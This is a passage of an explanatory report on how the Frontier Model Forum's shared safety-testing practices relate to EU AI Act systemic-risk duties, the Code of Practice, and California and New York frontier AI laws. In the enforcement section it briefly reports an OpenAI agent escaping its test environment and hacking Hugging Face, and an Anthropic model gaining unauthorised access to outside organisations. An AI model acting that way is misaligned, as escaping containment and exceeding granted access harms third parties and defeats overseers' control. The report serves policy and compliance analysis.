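# Shared safety-evaluation practices of frontier AI developers and the legal duties on systemic risk

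## The Frontier Model Forum, dangerous-capability tests and systemic-risk law

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit industry body in which leading AI developers work out common ways to test their models for severe risks and reduce those risks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023. Its publications describe practices but are not binding. The EU AI Act and US state laws now legally require the same companies to assess and reduce severe risks. Anyone comparing a Forum document with a statute has to determine how much of the statute the document can cover.

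### What a dangerous-capability test is

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Testers focus more on what the model can do than on what it normally agrees to do, because users sometimes find ways round a refusal.

Suppose, as a harmless example, that a government worried that AI might let anybody repair a mechanical watch. A tester could start with a written exam of a few hundred questions on springs and gears, and compare the model's score with the scores of working watchmakers. If the model does badly, the tester first checks that it had a fair chance, with good prompts, the right tools and several attempts (the field calls this effort elicitation). If the model does well, the exam still doesn't show that it can help someone else repair a watch. So the tester recruits 40 people who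 have never opened a watch, gives 20 of them the model and the other 20 only a search engine, and counts the working watches at the end of a weekend. Say 3 people succeed with the search engine and 14 with the model. The gap between 15% and 70% is a rough measure of what the model added, which testers call uplift.

Real tests look much like this. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test, which corresponds to the exam in the watch example. It has 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images, about practical problems in laboratory work on viruses. A research fund that the Forum now manages supported the work, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*.

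Developers usually run several tests and then debate what the combined results mean. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls the whole procedure a frontier capability assessment. It consists of a variety of tests and an analysis of the results, both based on threat modelling, which means working out who might do harm, by what steps, and at which step a model would help. In the watch example, threat modelling is the decision to worry about beginners with a free weekend rather than professionals with a workshop.

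### How a safety framework turns a result into a decision

A company's response to a test result, such as 14 repaired watches out of 20, depends on its safety framework, a published policy that sets out which risks the company tests for, which results trigger action and what action follows. The Frontier Model Forum lists five usual parts of a framework: identifying risks, setting thresholds, assessing models against them, adding safeguards, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks.

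A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which the framework requires added safeguards or a halt. For the watches, it might be "the model enables a person without training to repair a common watch." The company writes the threshold down before the test, runs the assessment, and judges whether the model has reached it. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), added safeguards follow when a model has reached the threshold and the system could enable serious harm without them, so reaching the threshold may not be enough to trigger action. The company might then train the model to refuse repair questions, monitor accounts for people who keep asking, check that both measures work, and release the model, or it might hold the model back.

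Most of the difficulty comes from the word "judges". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. A regulator would ask about the same gaps in the watches example, where nobody wrote down beforehand whether 14 out of 20 counts as a yes, nobody from outside did the counting, and it is unclear who could have stopped the release.

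### The Seoul commitments

Most frontier AI safety frameworks originated in commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, but the first came earlier. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* recounts that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023 and that the first such policy followed that September. It was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to develop and publish their own frameworks. By April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum counted 12 developers that had published one.

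Half of those 12 developers (Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI) are not on the Forum's membership list, so a practice common to the Forum's members may be far from universal among companies with frameworks. Companies that signed the same promise also adopted different policies. The Forum reported agreement on the general structure but "significant variation" in how companies carried it out, and it started a series of technical reports partly to narrow that variation.

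The Seoul promise was voluntary, but legislation has since begun to shape the frameworks. In November 2025 METR (2025) published a template framework based primarily on the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary code for meeting the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, and secondarily on existing company policies and California's SB 53. METR warned that the template might not fully comply with either regime and said it did not consider it state of the art. Companies can now consult the legal text as they write their frameworks, which early adopters could not do.

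### Who belongs to the Forum, who pays and what it can do

The Frontier Model Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had joined its four founders. Its *Membership* page listed all six companies in June 2025, and its annual report lists a board member from each, including Meta's director of AI policy and governance.

The most recent evidence leaves some doubt about whether Meta is still a member. When the Forum released a method for rating jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) in November 2026, the announcement included statements from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. Meta may have left, or it may simply not have offered a quotation for a document about cyber threats. The Forum's news list, which records Meta joining, showed no exit as of the summer of 2026, so six is still the best count of members. Meta's own framework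 is a better guide to whether it follows a particular practice than its Forum membership.

A company applying to join the Forum must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge the risks of such models and disclose its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also support outside research and evaluation, commit to at least three years of funding, and have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release. These entry conditions are the closest thing the Forum has to rules, and its membership page lists no penalty for a company that later fails to meet them.

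Member fees fund the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, a tiny fraction of its members' budgets. The four founders and several philanthropic donors contributed to the AI Safety Fund, a separate $12 million research initiative. The Forum took over managing the fund after the previous manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

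At the launch, the Frontier Model Forum's founders promised a charter, an executive board and an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds (*Our purpose*). The Forum's *Our mission* now lists an executive director, Chris Meserole, and an operating board of member representatives, but no advisory board. Four of the six board members in the annual report hold posts in policy or public affairs. Technical specialists contribute through workstreams on biology, cyber risks, security and safety frameworks, so the board's make-up is little indication of the quality of the technical work. But because the board represents the member companies, the companies under the legal duties oversee the body that describes good practice.

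The Forum's three mandates are to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information with each other. Under the third mandate, its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities in models, threats to them, and capabilities of concern, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

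US tax law treats the Forum as a 501(c)(6) organisation, the category for business associations. Such associations may lobby, but the Forum says it does not. It does speak to lawmakers when they ask, and Meserole testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026 (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). The Forum has no public authority to license a model, order a test or fine a developer. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan, is a separate body (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

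### What the Forum has published

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to the end of July 2026. Each brief covers a single topic, often at an early stage. The first, dated 24 October 2023, explained red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* gives an initial classification of the tests that developers run before release, based on public literature and advice from experts across the Forum. The technical reports describe in more detail how companies carry out their frameworks.

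| Subject | Issue briefs | Technical reports |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and frameworks | What is Red Teaming? (Oct 2023); Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations (Jul 2024); Components of Safety Frameworks (Nov 2024); Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations (Dec 2024); Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks (Feb 2025); Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks (Jul 2026) | Frontier Capability Assessments (Apr 2025); Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks (Jun 2025); Frontier Mitigations (Jun 2025); Third-Party Assessments (Aug 2025) |
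| Biology | Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations (Dec 2024); Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations (Mar 2025); Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds (May 2025); Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations (Jul 2025); Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools (Jul 2026) | None |
| Cyber and security | Foundational Security Practices (Jul 2024); AI for Cyber Defense (Nov 2024); Adversarial Distillation (Feb 2026); Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents (Jun 2026) | Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks (Feb 2026) |
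| Compute, monitoring and incidents | Measuring Training Compute (May 2024); Chain of Thought Monitorability (Jan 2026); Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks (May 2026) | None |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The page also has a January 2026 research update on nuclear security, Meserole's testimony, and five public comments. The comments concern misuse of dual-use models (September 2024), chemical and biological AI models (December 2024), the US AI Action Plan (March 2025), a draft standard on testing (September 2025) and the security of AI agents (March 2026). All five are responses to US government bodies. The page lists no comments to the European Commission, which matters for readers who hope to use these documents under EU law.

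The latest publication is the jailbreak rating method, which Ferreira (2026) covered on 10 November 2026 in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Frontier Model Forum presents it as a preliminary Version 1.0 in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* and invites public comment until 21 December 2026.

### An emerging practice and a binding rule

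Eight of the 18 briefs have deliberately cautious titles that include "preliminary", "emerging" or "early". On its home page, the Frontier Model Forum also calls its report on capability assessments a "snapshot" of current practices. The report covers techniques that developers already use and others still under development.

A binding rule would require a developer to test for a given danger before release, and would let an authority demand proof and punish noncompliance. A statement of emerging practice describes what some developers do, such as comparing beginners who have the model with beginners who do not. It can be accurate even if a particular company has never run such a comparison. It usually sets no minimum, so a test with 20 beginners and a test with 200 might both fit the description. The companies can also revise it without a legislature whenever their methods change. This flexibility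 is useful because last year's test may already be too easy, but it is awkward for a compliance officer, who needs a definite minimum. Practice can still have legal force where a law or the Code refers to it, but that force comes from the law.

In the EU AI Act, systemic risk means, roughly, a risk that arises from the most capable general-purpose models and can spread widely, with serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Legislators chose computing power as the way to identify these models. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the EU threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps spent on training), while California and New York set theirs at 10^26. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore be above the European threshold but below the American ones.

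For membership purposes, the Forum instead defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A model can lose that status once a rival that matches or beats it has been widely deployed for 12 months, whereas the computing power used to train it does not change. The Forum concentrates on public safety and security, especially CBRN and cyber threats, while the EU's definition covers a wider range of risks.

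When the Forum launched, people asked about its influence on regulation. In Fortune (2023), the commentator Fagan accepted that regulators need what companies know, and held that preventing lax rules "is the burden of the policymaker". Legislatures have since set legal duties for the companies, and the companies have documented much of their practice. It remains an open question whether practices that companies wrote for themselves can satisfy those duties.

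## What the law requires and what weight it gives to industry standards

Whether a company can meet a legal duty by following a Forum document depends on how the duty is worded. For the EU, that wording is in Articles 51 to 56 of the AI Act. Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments changed the status that a code of practice can have but left the safety duties on the most capable models unchanged.

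### Which models the EU duties cover

Article 51 creates the class of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model belongs to it if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. This threshold is unchanged in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026.

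A provider (roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) can challenge the presumption, though not easily. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after the provider learns that it will. The provider may include arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds them unconvincing, the model stays in the class. The Commission can also, on its own initiative, designate a model that falls below 10^25 operations. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains these rules in full.

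The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement published with artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update it or give providers a quick way to contest it. A year later, the threshold had not changed. A smaller company whose model passes it therefore has the same duties as OpenAI, even if it has never run a controlled trial with human participants. The Code allows small and medium-sized companies to comply in simpler ways where that is proportionate.

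Article 3(65) also limits "systemic risk" to risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. A danger that much weaker models pose to the same degree therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however serious it is. To argue this, a developer needs to compare its model with older ones. An uplift trial can provide that comparison if some of the control group use an older model instead of a search engine.

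### The four duties in Article 55

Every provider of a general-purpose model has duties on documentation and copyright. Article 55(1) adds four for providers of models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use
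- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

A Forum document is most likely to matter legally under the evaluation duty. Providers must evaluate "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The Act defines neither "standardised" nor "state of the art", and the two requirements can conflict. Developers need time to agree on a common procedure, and the models may have outgrown it by then. A question set that every company uses is standardised in the ordinary sense, but it no longer reflects the state of the art if all new models score close to 100%. Conversely, an experiment that one laboratory devised last month might be the best in the world, but it would not yet be standardised.

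One sensible reading is that developers should use a common method but update the content to keep up with the models. In the watch-repair example, they would standardise the random split of beginners into two groups, the equal time limit and the rule for deciding what counts as a working watch, while the watches could get harder every year. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority, so this remains one possible reading. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out its own view. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

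On this reading, a Forum report is useful evidence that a procedure is common among leading developers. It is weaker evidence that the procedure is state of the art, because a common practice can be out of date and because the companies subject to the duty wrote the report. A regulator would probably want other evidence too, such as recent research or an outside laboratory's view.

The wording about protocols and tools applies only to the duty to evaluate models. The duty to assess and mitigate risks has no such wording, and the cybersecurity duty requires an "adequate" level of protection. A company could run the watch trial exactly as the Forum recommends, find a gap of 55 percentage points between the groups, and release the model with no added safeguards. It might have evaluated the model properly, but it would still have a serious problem under the duty to mitigate.

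### Three ways to show compliance

Article 55(2) gives providers three ways to show that they meet these duties. They differ in how much the provider still has to prove.

| Way of showing compliance | Legal effect | Where a Forum document could enter |
|---|---|---|
| A code of practice | The provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published | As evidence that a method is state of the art, where the code leaves the choice of method open |
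| A harmonised standard | Presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duty | Only as material for the people who draft the standard |
| Alternative adequate means | None in advance; the Commission assesses what the provider offers | As one exhibit in the provider's own case |

A harmonised standard is a European standard adopted at the Commission's request to help apply EU law. If a company follows one, the authority must start by presuming that the company complies. No Forum document can have this effect, because the Commission didn't request it and no European standards body adopted it. The presumption also applies only to what the standard covers. If a standard covered evaluation but not cybersecurity, a company that followed it would still have to show some other way that its cybersecurity complies.

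On paper, the Code has a weaker effect than a harmonised standard, because signatories can use their adherence to demonstrate compliance but Article 55 attaches no presumption to it. In practice the difference may be small for now, since no harmonised standard is in place yet for Article 55 and the Code is the only document with official backing. The Commission and the AI Board, on which each member state has a representative, have confirmed that the Code is adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). On the same page, the Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other methods would give them. The confirmation covers only the Code, so a company that follows a Forum report still has to persuade the AI Office that the report's method is good enough.

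A provider that uses neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means", but the Code may still be the benchmark for judging them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects a provider either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If that is right, a provider that has not signed still has to match the Code in substance, and Forum reports would help only where they cover what the Code covers.

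Article 56(6) used to let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" across the Union. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed that power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties, taking utmost account of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. So the Code remains voluntary, and the Commission has lost one way of extending it to companies that refused to sign. But it can still lay down common rules itself under Article 56(9) if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

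Article 56(8) gives industry practice a slower route into the Code. It requires the AI Office to encourage reviews of the codes "in particular in light of emerging standards", and to help assess available standards. A Forum practice that became a recognised standard could therefore be adopted into the Code and gain its legal weight.

### The Code's ten commitments

The Code has three chapters. Two, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is for the few providers with systemic-risk models and contains ten commitments, each divided into more detailed measures.

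| Commitment | What a signatory undertakes |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety and Security Framework | Write, apply and update a state-of-the-art framework, and give it to the AI Office |
| 2. Systemic risk identification | Work out which systemic risks the model poses and write scenarios for them |
| 3. Systemic risk analysis | Gather outside information, evaluate the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is |
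| 4. Systemic risk acceptance determination | Define risk tiers with safety margins, and proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Build in safeguards such as filtering, refusal training and staged access |
| 6. Security mitigations | Protect the model against theft and unauthorised access |
| 7. Model Reports | Report the risk assessment and safeguards to the AI Office before release |
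| 8. Responsibility allocation | Assign oversight and ownership of risks, with enough resources |
| 9. Serious incident reporting | Track, document and report serious incidents |
| 10. Documentation and transparency | Keep records for at least ten years and publish summaries where needed to reduce risk |

The commitments form a loop. Before release, the signatory identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory adds safeguards and starts again from identification. Between full rounds, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it has set in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute.

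Deadlines start early and leave developers little time to wait for an industry body to settle what good practice is. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that a training run will pass 10^25 operations and notifies the Commission on the last permitted day, 15 March. Under the Code, it must confirm its framework within four weeks of the notification, so by 12 April, and in any case at least two weeks before release. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

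The chapter's first recital sets out its state-of-the-art principle. Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. If a model cannot tell a mainspring from a balance wheel, even with good elicitation, a written exam may be enough to rule out the watch-repair risk without recruiting 40 beginners. If the model passes, the exam has not ruled out the risk, and under the principle the company has more reason to run the trial with beginners. The testing described in the same Forum document might therefore be enough for a weak model but far too little for a strong one.

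Signatories must also update the framework itself so that it remains at least state of the art. A company that copied a 2025 Forum technical report into its framework couldn't rely on it indefinitely.

Some of the chapter's provisions give more support to shared work. One recital lists the sharing of evaluation methods and infrastructure as an advantage of cooperation. Under another, signatories may be able to rely on international standards as far as these cover the chapter. A Forum brief in its present form would not count as such a standard. Measure 1.1 requires each signatory to estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, and the estimate may draw on forecasts and surveys "produced with other providers". The Code therefore plainly allows companies to use joint work for this purpose, although each signatory must still justify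 its own estimate and state its uncertainties.

### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code. Five of them are members of the Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, the only other company on the Forum's last published membership list, is not among the signatories. It announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it believed went beyond the Act.

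The other 16 signatories include Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere and IBM. Elon Musk's xAI, which is outside the Forum, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two large Chinese developers, are not on the list.

A company that signed the whole Code is not necessarily carrying out all ten safety commitments. Many of the 21 signatories are small or specialised developers that may have no systemic-risk model, as the drafters' estimate of 5 to 15 providers suggests. The companies that matter most for the safety chapter are probably the five Forum members, xAI and a handful of others. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says in general terms that most of the relevant providers have signed and are implementing the Code.

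Five companies now have to apply both the Forum's methods and the Code's commitments to the same models, so they have a strong reason to make the two compatible. This helps anyone who wants to rely on Forum practice. Meta also has to satisfy Article 55, but without the Code.

Signatories have set up the Signatory Taskforce to help them apply the Code coherently. The AI Office chairs it, and a document called the Vademecum contains its rules of procedure and list of members. Article 56 gives powers to the Commission, the AI Office and the Board but doesn't mention a taskforce, so an understanding reached in the taskforce has no statutory force of its own. It may still carry more weight in practice than a Forum publication, because the regulator takes part in the discussion. The five Forum members can describe a shared test to the AI Office and find out whether it would be acceptable. Neither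 the Forum itself nor Meta is a signatory.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can now request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini summarised in WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million, and €600 million for a company with turnover of €20 billion.

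A company can be fined even if its model is not dangerous. The grounds in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* include intentionally or negligently giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in answer to a request, or refusing access to a model. Companies therefore have reason to be careful when citing shared practice. A company that tells the AI Office it "follows Forum practice" on a test, when it used a fraction of the participants or skipped the elicitation, could be fined for the misleading statement as well as having an inadequate test.

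In the most serious cases, the Commission can take a model off the market. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September 2026 that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit holding the new powers had only 36 staff a few days before those powers began. The safety chapter's drafters had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit and 200 for carrying out the Act as a whole. The AI Office also has outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, whose work includes model testing. Even so, 36 people can't rerun every developer's evaluations.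 They will have to rely heavily on what companies send them, and a common format would make those documents easier to read and compare. This may be the best practical argument for shared practice in Europe, and it doesn't depend on legal presumptions.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55. The Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that more than 30 providers received requests, and describes one track on safety and another on copyright and transparency.

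Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office asked both companies for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

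Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, and its text supports both readings. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. Until this is settled, a company can't be sure how much of its internal testing falls under the duties.

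*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic a further request, asking how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also describes an open letter from civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers, which urges EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The letter objects that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. So far nobody outside the AI Office knows how it would treat a provider that answered an Article 55 question by pointing to a Forum report.

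### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, explicitly mentions industry practice, while Article 55 does not. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it approaches a list of subjects, the first of which is incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

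A company covered by SB 53 must describe its approach to shared practice in its framework. The law doesn't require the company to adopt any particular practice, and doesn't treat it as safe for adopting one. A framework would probably meet the requirement if it said that the developer considers Forum reports and departs from them where its own research is better. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a company can ignore the Forum completely if its own tests are good enough.

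The clause has force mainly because SB 53 also requires the developer to comply with its own published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a company writes that it runs human trials in line with a named Forum report before every major release, skipping a trial could break the law, even though the report itself is not binding. A cautious lawyer might therefore keep the framework vague. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats the level of detail California expects as one of the choices still open. It describes the underlying bargain as the state trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the means to check what the companies claim.

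SB 53 doesn't define "industry-consensus best practices" or mention the Forum. The Forum's technical reports arguably fit the term, since they record what several leading developers do. Its briefs with "preliminary" in the title fit less well, and even a practice that all its members agree on might lack consensus in the wider industry.

New York has moved towards California's approach. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's, including the framework duty and its reference to industry practice. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also followed California, according to Singer and colleagues, so a large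 developer may soon have to explain its use of shared practice in three states.

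## How to match a shared practice to a legal duty

A compliance officer relying on a Forum document should compare it with the legal duty one requirement at a time. A law and an industry document about the same danger share many words, so they look alike even when a company could follow one and break the other.

### Splitting the duty and grading the match

The officer first breaks the duty into elements small enough that two people with the same evidence would probably agree on each. For each element, the officer notes who must act, on which model, when, how strictly and with what proof.

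For example, under Measure 1.3 of the Code, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories "will include a changelog" that describes how and why they updated the framework, with a version number and a date. The signatory has to do this at every update, because "will" leaves no exception for small changes. The duty attaches to the framework, so it covers every model under that framework. The changelog itself is the proof that the signatory complied.

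The officer then looks for matching text, first in the shared practice and then in the company's own framework. The Frontier Model Forum's November 2024 brief, *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, recommends that companies specify a process for updating their frameworks and consider noting when they will make material updates public. It doesn't mention a changelog. Suppose the company's own framework has version numbers and dates but gives no reasons for the changes.

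To grade each text, it helps to imagine a company that does everything the text requires and takes every exception it offers.

- **Met:** this company would satisfy the element.
- **Partly met:** it would satisfy some of the element, or all of it only by choosing to do more than the text requires.
- **Absent:** nothing in the text would lead it to satisfy the element.

For the changelog, the Forum's brief gets "absent" and the company's framework gets "partly met". The framework's grade matters more, because the company has to satisfy the duty whether or not the Forum has written about it. The brief's grade only shows whether the company can cite the Forum in support.

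The officer should record the reason for each grade, the wording that decided it, and the version of each document. Without the version, nobody can tell later whether the grade still holds. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how fast these texts change. METR based an early version on the Code's third draft, revised it in August 2025 to match the final Code, and had added California's SB 53 by November.

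The November version also has a key marking which passages derive from the Code's list of required contents or the AI Act, which from the Code's general requirement to describe risk processes, which from SB 53, and which from none of these. A company adapting the template can see which sentences to check against the law before deleting them. METR puts best practices in the group that derives from none of these sources, and quotes the Code's definition of state of the art as something that "goes beyond best practice". A Forum document can therefore match a measure's wording and still fall short of what the measure requires.

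It is easy to overlook which models a text covers. A model can lose the Forum's "frontier" label but stay in the EU's systemic-risk class, so a practice written for frontier models may count only as "partly met", even if the rest of its wording fits the duty.

The phrase "as appropriate" appears in both the Forum's brief and the Code. In the brief, it lets a company leave something out. But signatories of the Code have agreed to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, so a signatory that skips a step as inappropriate should have a reason connected to risk, and the officer should write it down.

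### Where mappings go wrong

The simplest mistake is to match words instead of obligations. The Frontier Model Forum's brief recommends that companies outline how they will "continually assess and monitor the adequacy of mitigation measures". A keyword search would pair this with Measure 8.1 of the Code, on responsibility for risk, because both concern monitoring. But the Forum's sentence describes an activity, while the fuller version of Measure 8.1 puts an executive in charge of it. A company could check its safeguards every day without making anyone at senior level responsible for the checks.

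Another mistake is to read "some developers do this" as "all developers do this". In 2025, Lily Stelling and co-authors compared the safety and security measures in the third draft of the Code with safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents from more than a dozen companies. They listed relevant excerpts beside each measure, and for most measures they found quotations from at least five companies. They offered this as evidence of precedent and said that it did not indicate legal compliance.

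Five companies are enough to show that the drafters didn't invent a measure, but they may be a minority of the companies in the study, and a relevant quotation may cover only part of the measure. This helps explain why CSET (2025), a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, could conclude that the final chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". CSET cited a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to risks such as bioterrorism. The two findings are compatible because Stelling and her co-authors looked for similar text, while CSET asked how thoroughly companies managed their risks.

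Any claim in a mapping that a practice is common, or even universal, should include the date and the number and names of the companies it covers. In the 2024 brief, the Frontier Model Forum reported that every existing safety framework contained a commitment to take action, such as restricting development and deployment, if safeguards were inadequate. At that point only a few companies had published a framework, and the Forum cited four as examples.

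The most serious mistake is to treat a published policy as proof of conduct. METR's template turns Measure 8.1 into sentences with blanks for job titles, and a company could type "Chief Risk Officer" into a blank without employing one. Its text would then be marked "met" even though the company failed the duty. The officer doing the matching needs a separate column for evidence of what happened, such as an appointment letter, committee minutes or a budget, and should leave it empty until somebody has seen the document.

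Company statements about alignment with the Code belong on the policy side of that line. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) came out on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. It describes OpenAI's testing before release, published system cards, use of outside experts, and work with the Forum and with government institutes in the US and the UK. It does not go through the Code measure by measure, so an officer could use it to find evidence but could hardly grade anything from it.

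OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a better starting point. OpenAI (2026) said when it published the framework in May that the document explained how the company's practices aligned with the Code and California's law. The company's older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the legal requirements, so anyone mapping OpenAI's policies has to read both. The May announcement lists the new framework's subjects, including risk assessment, model reporting, security and incident response. Responsibility for risk is not on the list, so for Measure 8.1 the officer would have to search the framework itself.

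How much a mapping can show about a company's conduct, beyond its written policy, depends on who does it. Martino Lena (2026) argued in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that safety depends partly on decisions about what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that providers don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposed a public taxonomy to make them visible. Her objection applies more strongly to the public than to the AI Office, since signatories must explain to the Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable and how they decided to proceed. They have to publish only summaries, and CSET pointed out that even this is required only under limited conditions. An outside researcher can grade a company's text quite well but usually has little evidence of its conduct.

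### What Measure 8.1 requires

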